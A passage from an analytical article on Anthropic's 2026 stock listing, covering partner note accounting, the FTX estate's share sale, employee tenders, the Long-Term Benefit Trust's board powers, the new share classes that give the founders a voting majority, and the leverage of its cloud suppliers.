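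The charge accounts for 90% of the net loss, and the operating loss accounts for under 1%. Other items make up the remaining $7.6 billion or so. The notes rose in value again in the third quarter, which brought the charge for the first nine months to $94.3 billion.

The loss involved no cash, and Mowshowitz treats it as an accounting effect because the notes were "already de facto converted". But the charge measures a real cost to the other shareholders. Amazon can get shares worth $58.90 for $3.37, which dilutes everyone else's stake. Anthropic accepted those terms when it was a much smaller company, and the cost appears in the accounts only as the share price rises.

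### The partners' gains

Amazon (2025) reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments for the third quarter of 2025, and Amazon (2026) reported $16.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Amazon told Fortune that the 2026 gain came from the Series G and from the conversion of some notes into preferred stock. These gains are much smaller than Anthropic's charge because Amazon excludes changes in the notes' value from its net income until the notes convert.

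On its balance sheet at the end of September 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion, with $146.2 billion in notes and $92.5 billion in preferred stock. It had invested about $18 billion. Anthropic valued the same notes on the same date at $130.5 billion, which is $15.7 billion less. Cape Fear Advisors expect some gap, because the value of a debt to its issuer depends partly on the issuer's own credit, but find no explanation for one this large. Amazon also valued its preferred stock at only $56.40 a share, against $79.44 for the notes, because it updates the preferred stock's value only when a new transaction sets a price. A partner's stated gain therefore depends heavily on its accounting method.

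Alphabet, Google's parent, attributes its investment gains "largely" to "a private company" that it does not name. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but outsiders can't tell how much of the gains came from Anthropic.

Zinner puts Amazon at 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock after the listing and Google at 13.4%, generally without voting rights. Amazon's economic interest is probably larger, because its notes and preferred stock together represented about 3.5 billion shares, while 14.6% of the roughly 13.4 billion shares outstanding is only about 2 billion. If the cap kept the rest as notes, Amazon has a claim on about 19% of the fully diluted company.

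### The FTX estate's sale

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had paid about $500 million for its shares in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate held the shares, nearly 8% of the company, and needed cash for creditors. According to its court filings, the estate sold the stake in two parts in 2024. In March it agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to about two dozen buyers for $884 million. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, bought about $500 million worth, and the trading firm Jane Street was another large buyer. The estate sold the remaining 15 million shares around the end of May for $452 million, with the venture firm G Squared as the largest buyer. The shares reportedly had no voting rights, and Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

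Both parts sold for about $30 a share, or $3 after the later split. This price was in line with the $18 billion valuation of the Menlo round a few months earlier, even though a forced seller would be expected to accept a discount. The estate sold $1.3 billion of stock, more than the $750 million that Menlo and its co-investors reportedly invested. The sale is better evidence for the $18 billion valuation than the round itself, because more buyers paid more money at that price and the seller had no interest in flattering Anthropic.

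At the listing price of $83, the 44.5 million shares (445 million after the split) would have been worth about $36.9 billion, nearly 28 times what the estate received. The stake would have shrunk from nearly 8% of the company to about 2.5% on a fully diluted basis. The announced rounds caused only part of that dilution, and much of the rest came from partner notes converting at low prices and from stock issued to staff.

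### Staff sales and the listing

Anthropic ran its first reported buyback for staff in May 2025, two months after the Series E valued it at $58 billion pre-money. Current and former employees with at least two years' service could reportedly sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, at the Series E price of about $5.61. Shares sold for $2 million in the buyback would have been worth about $30 million at the listing.

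The next sale was larger, and the buyers were outside investors. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was arranging the sale at the same $350 billion pre-money valuation as the Series G. Some reports give the post-money figure, $380 billion. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* adds that current and former staff needed at least a year's service to take part. It is unclear how much staff sold, but if they sold the full $5 billion to $6 billion at the Series G price, the buyers' shares were worth $16 billion to $19 billion at the listing nine months later.

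Neither sale is strong evidence of what Anthropic was worth, because the company used the price from its latest round instead of letting buyers and sellers set one. Limits on who could sell, and in 2025 on how much they could sell, also kept the supply of shares low. Employees may also accept a price they think is too low because they want to buy a house or spread their risk.

By spring 2026, demand for existing shares far exceeded supply. Caproasia mentions reported offers from venture capital firms in April at an $800 billion valuation, more than twice the Series G valuation. Fortune (2026) reports that in late April Anthropic gave investors 48 hours to submit the size of their offers for a block of shares, and describes buyers willing to wire hundreds of thousands of dollars to brokers. Prices in such a market mostly reflect how few shares are for sale, but anyone who bought at an $800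 billion valuation still made money at the listing, before brokers' fees.

The listing gave existing holders another chance to sell. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was working on a plan to let them sell shares in the offering and was considering longer-than-usual lockups (periods after a listing when existing holders may not sell). Only the seven co-founders sold, and their shares made up about 2% of the public offering.

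## What the charter and prospectus show about control

The seven co-founders sold few of their shares at the listing and gained a majority of the general stockholder vote. The Trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors, and outside investors lost the one board seat they could fill. Anthropic reached this arrangement by amending its charter several times between 2023 and 2026.

### The Trust's timetable

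The Series C charter created the Class T stock, which the Trust uses to elect directors, and a board seat for Series C and later investors to fill. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, which led the round, joined the board.

At first the Trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number would reach three on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

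Fundraising could therefore bring the Trust's majority forward, and it apparently did. Longterm Wiki, an AI-generated database, dates the last step to November 2024, two and a half years before the deadline. That would mean Anthropic passed $6 billion eight months earlier, around March 2024, when Amazon paid the last $2.75 billion of its first commitment. The funding rounds up to then had raised only about $2 billion, so the partners' money must have counted towards the total. If the date is right, Amazon's convertible notes helped bring the Trust its majority, though they gave Amazon no votes.

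The Trust was slow to use its rights:

| Date | What changed | Seats the Trust could fill | Directors it had chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, joins | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | The timetable reaches its last step | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| February 2026 | A new charter provides for seven seats; Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins | 4 of 7 | 3 |
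| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 4 of 7 | 3 |

Directors chosen by the Trust first became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, the date that *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) gives for Narasimhan's appointment. The Trust had gained the right to a majority about 17 months earlier. When Kreps left in May, the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and under the charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. Kreps's seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). For more than four months, while Anthropic prepared to go public, Amodei's side would have won any vote that split the board between these two groups.

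The larger, seven-seat board also suited the founders because Dario and Daniela Amodei could both stay on it. With five seats, three Trust directors and one investor director would have left only one seat for the two of them.

### How stockholders could change the Trust

From the beginning, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. On Longterm Wiki's reading of the certificate of incorporation (the main charter document), a change initially required either 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T stock and non-voting preferred stock, or separate majorities of the founders and the preferred stockholders. A year after the timetable's last step, so probably in November 2025, the requirements rose to either 85% of the voting power or 75% of the founders' voting common stock plus other approvals.

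The blog AI Lab Watch argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless if a supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trustees. Anthropic had published neither the size of the supermajority nor the trust agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a few large stockholders, perhaps including Amazon and Google, could do this. Others imagined an activist investor who buys enough shares to reach the threshold, installs managers who care only about profit, and sells when the share price rises.

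Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, call the rule a deliberate failsafe. The Trust was an experiment, and someone had to be able to fix it if it worked badly. The threshold rises as the Trust gains power because the company should by then have more experience with the arrangement and less need to change it.

The share counts mostly support the lawyers, at least on the risk of a takeover by investors. The founders own about 240 million shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion together. After the listing, this was about 17% of the outstanding stock not owned by Amazon and Google, and it must have been higher before Anthropic issued the new shares. Holders of just over 15% could defeat an 85% vote, so the founders could probably have blocked one if they stayed united. The other route already required most of them to agree. But the rule gave the Trust much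 less protection against founders and investors acting together. AI Lab Watch was also right that the public couldn't check any of this at the time.

In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but said a supermajority of investors could still end it. By September that supermajority rule was no longer in the certificate. loops found that converting the Class T share into ordinary stock now required the Trust's own consent, and inferred that the still-secret trust agreement must contain any way of dissolving the Trust. On 22 October Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus, according to Rijo. Investors in every private round had bought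 their shares before the public could read the agreement.

### Investor rights after the Series C

No lead investor in the Series E, F, G or H is known to have a board seat of its own. In October 2026 Razavi still appeared to hold the only seat that preferred stockholders elected, although those four rounds had raised $111.5 billion.

Vetoes are harder to trace. An earlier version of the certificate required either 61% of the directors or the investors' director to approve certain matters, which were named only in an unpublished agreement. Three directors out of five are 60%, so a bare Trust majority could not have approved those matters without at least one other director. According to loops, this rule had been removed by September 2026. The certificate then left the investors' director with one notable power. If that director did not approve certain share issues, such as a new staff option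 plan, existing investors gained protections against dilution.

The investors' rights agreement and the voting agreement were also private during these rounds. Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement with the prospectus, but individual investors in private companies often negotiate separate letters that outsiders rarely see. A Series F or Series G investor may therefore have had an unreported right to information or consultation.

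An investor may also have influence without any such right. In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would probably enrich dictators. He reasoned that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it hard to stay at the frontier without some of it. He also wrote that a company finds it harder to refuse an investor's requests when it hopes for more money in the next round. He proposed to take purely financial investments and to refuse if the investors asked for anything else.

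Gulf funds invested soon afterwards. The Qatar Investment Authority joined the Series F that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led the Series G. Anthropic had reportedly excluded Saudi buyers from the FTX estate's sale in 2024, so it had become more open to the region's money, or at least more selective about it. There is no public evidence that either fund asked for or got a change in policy. The memo strongly suggests that Anthropic's chief executive took this kind of influence seriously, but it is weak evidence that anyone has used it. The danger is probably smaller now that the company has well over $100 billion in cash and can sell shares to the public.

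### Five classes of stock

The listing replaced the old mixture of common and preferred stock with five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly corporate partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
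| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Class F share was new, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company, which The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes as one of the smallest stakes held by any founder and chief executive at a listing in recent decades. In September the company asked its stockholders to approve the arrangement, which resembles one at the software company Palantir.

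Stockholders decide nearly everything by the general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning to Class A holders that their votes will not normally change any result. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1% of the vote.

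A majority of the founders, currently four of the seven, decides how to use the Class F votes. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary stockholders decide the outcome. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes go to it as well, and it passes.

The Class F share ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three founders were left, the share would continue, and two of them would control every general vote.

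Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If they all did so today, they would own about 2.5% of the outstanding shares but still have 50.1% of the vote. Rijo found in the exhibits that two charities have given the chief executive irrevocable proxies, so Dario Amodei can also vote their shares.

Employees hold Class E stock, which they lose if they go to work for a competitor. Under Anthropic's prospectus, they can vote only on "certain limited matters", but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Since neither group votes on the Trust's choice of directors, this is presumably a power to change the Trust's rights, not to reject a particular appointment. How much it weakens the Trust depends on how many employees have to agree, since popular founders might easily win over a bare majority of staff but would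 find a large supermajority much harder to get.

### Is the mission protected from investors?

Outside investors now have very little formal power. Someone who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. After the Class F share ends, such a buyer could win only three seats, and only gradually. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups serving three-year terms, so stockholders would elect only some of the directors each year. The Trust would still choose the other four directors.

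However, protecting directors from investors does not by itself protect the mission, because the founders and employees who can overrule the Trust are investors too. At the listing price, a founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, and much of the staff's wealth is in Anthropic stock. The founders' pledges reduce this conflict of interest, but holding back a profitable model would still cost the founders and employees a great deal of money.

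The Trust's powers are also fairly narrow. It acts mainly by choosing directors, and according to the prospectus it has no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz, however, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. In the September certificate, loops found a right to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Notice gives the trustees time to object, but they would depend on their directors to stop the plan. Zinner adds that one of the four Trust seats requires additional approval, which may limit the Trust's freedom to fill its majority.

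Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. One of the five seats is empty, and the others are held by Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, was among the first trustees but left in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and its current membership partly supports that view.

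The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic" and must notify the board's nominating and governance committee in advance. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the Trust elects most of its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, where she helps oversee governance and learns of new trustees before they take office.

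OpenAI's experience in November 2023 suggests how a serious conflict might go. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him four days later under pressure from staff and investors. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but it wasn't enough to make the decision last. Anthropic's Trust is better placed in one respect, because it could replace directors who resigned under pressure, but it has not yet opposed the founders in public.

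### What the founders gained

Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors and preferred stockholders elected one. Stockholders now fill all three seats in a general vote, in which the founders hold a majority. The founders therefore control the seat that Anthropic created for investors at the Series C. Razavi or any other investor in that seat would need their support to be re-elected.

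The founders and the Trust both have more power than they had at the Series C, and investors have less. The founders did not take any seats from the Trust. Under Delaware law, a merger or a charter amendment normally needs approval from the board and then from the stockholders. With a full board, the Trust's four directors could stop a sale of the company by voting together, and so could the founders. The Trust's directors could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but the founders could keep him on the board.

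The founders probably have more control than the Trust, although the formal division of power looks balanced. They run the company, choose three directors without anyone else's approval, and have a way to overrule the Trust, which has no comparable way to overrule them. The Trust also has to keep its four seats filled and its four directors in agreement, and in 2026 it left one seat empty for months. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic while the Class F share exists, and the Trust to take over once enough of the founders are gone.

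### Partners without votes

After the listing, Amazon and Google together owned 28% of Anthropic's outstanding stock, but their Class N shares generally carried no votes. They cannot convert the shares to gain votes themselves, because Class N stock becomes Class A stock only when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, who then gets the votes.

The partners' leverage comes from their other dealings with Anthropic. They supply much of Claude's computing capacity and, with Microsoft, run the cloud marketplaces that bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts also set conditions on some of Anthropic's financing and govern what happens if it does not pay its rent. A supplier that delayed new capacity, or promoted a rival's models to its cloud customers, could hurt Anthropic more quickly than a stockholder could at an annual meeting.

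Amazon and Google would also lose money by using their contracts to pressure Anthropic. Their stakes in the company are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Anthropic owes them large minimum payments for years. Anthropic also has several suppliers, so no single one can cut off all of its compute or sales. According to Zinner, the existence of the contracts is not in itself evidence that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

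The suppliers' leverage would matter most when Anthropic wanted something they did not, such as slowing the release of new models. Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the capacity it had ordered, while the suppliers lost sales and their share prices fell. The suppliers could not vote against the decision, but the directors would know that the next contract, and perhaps the next delivery of chips, depended on companies that opposed it.
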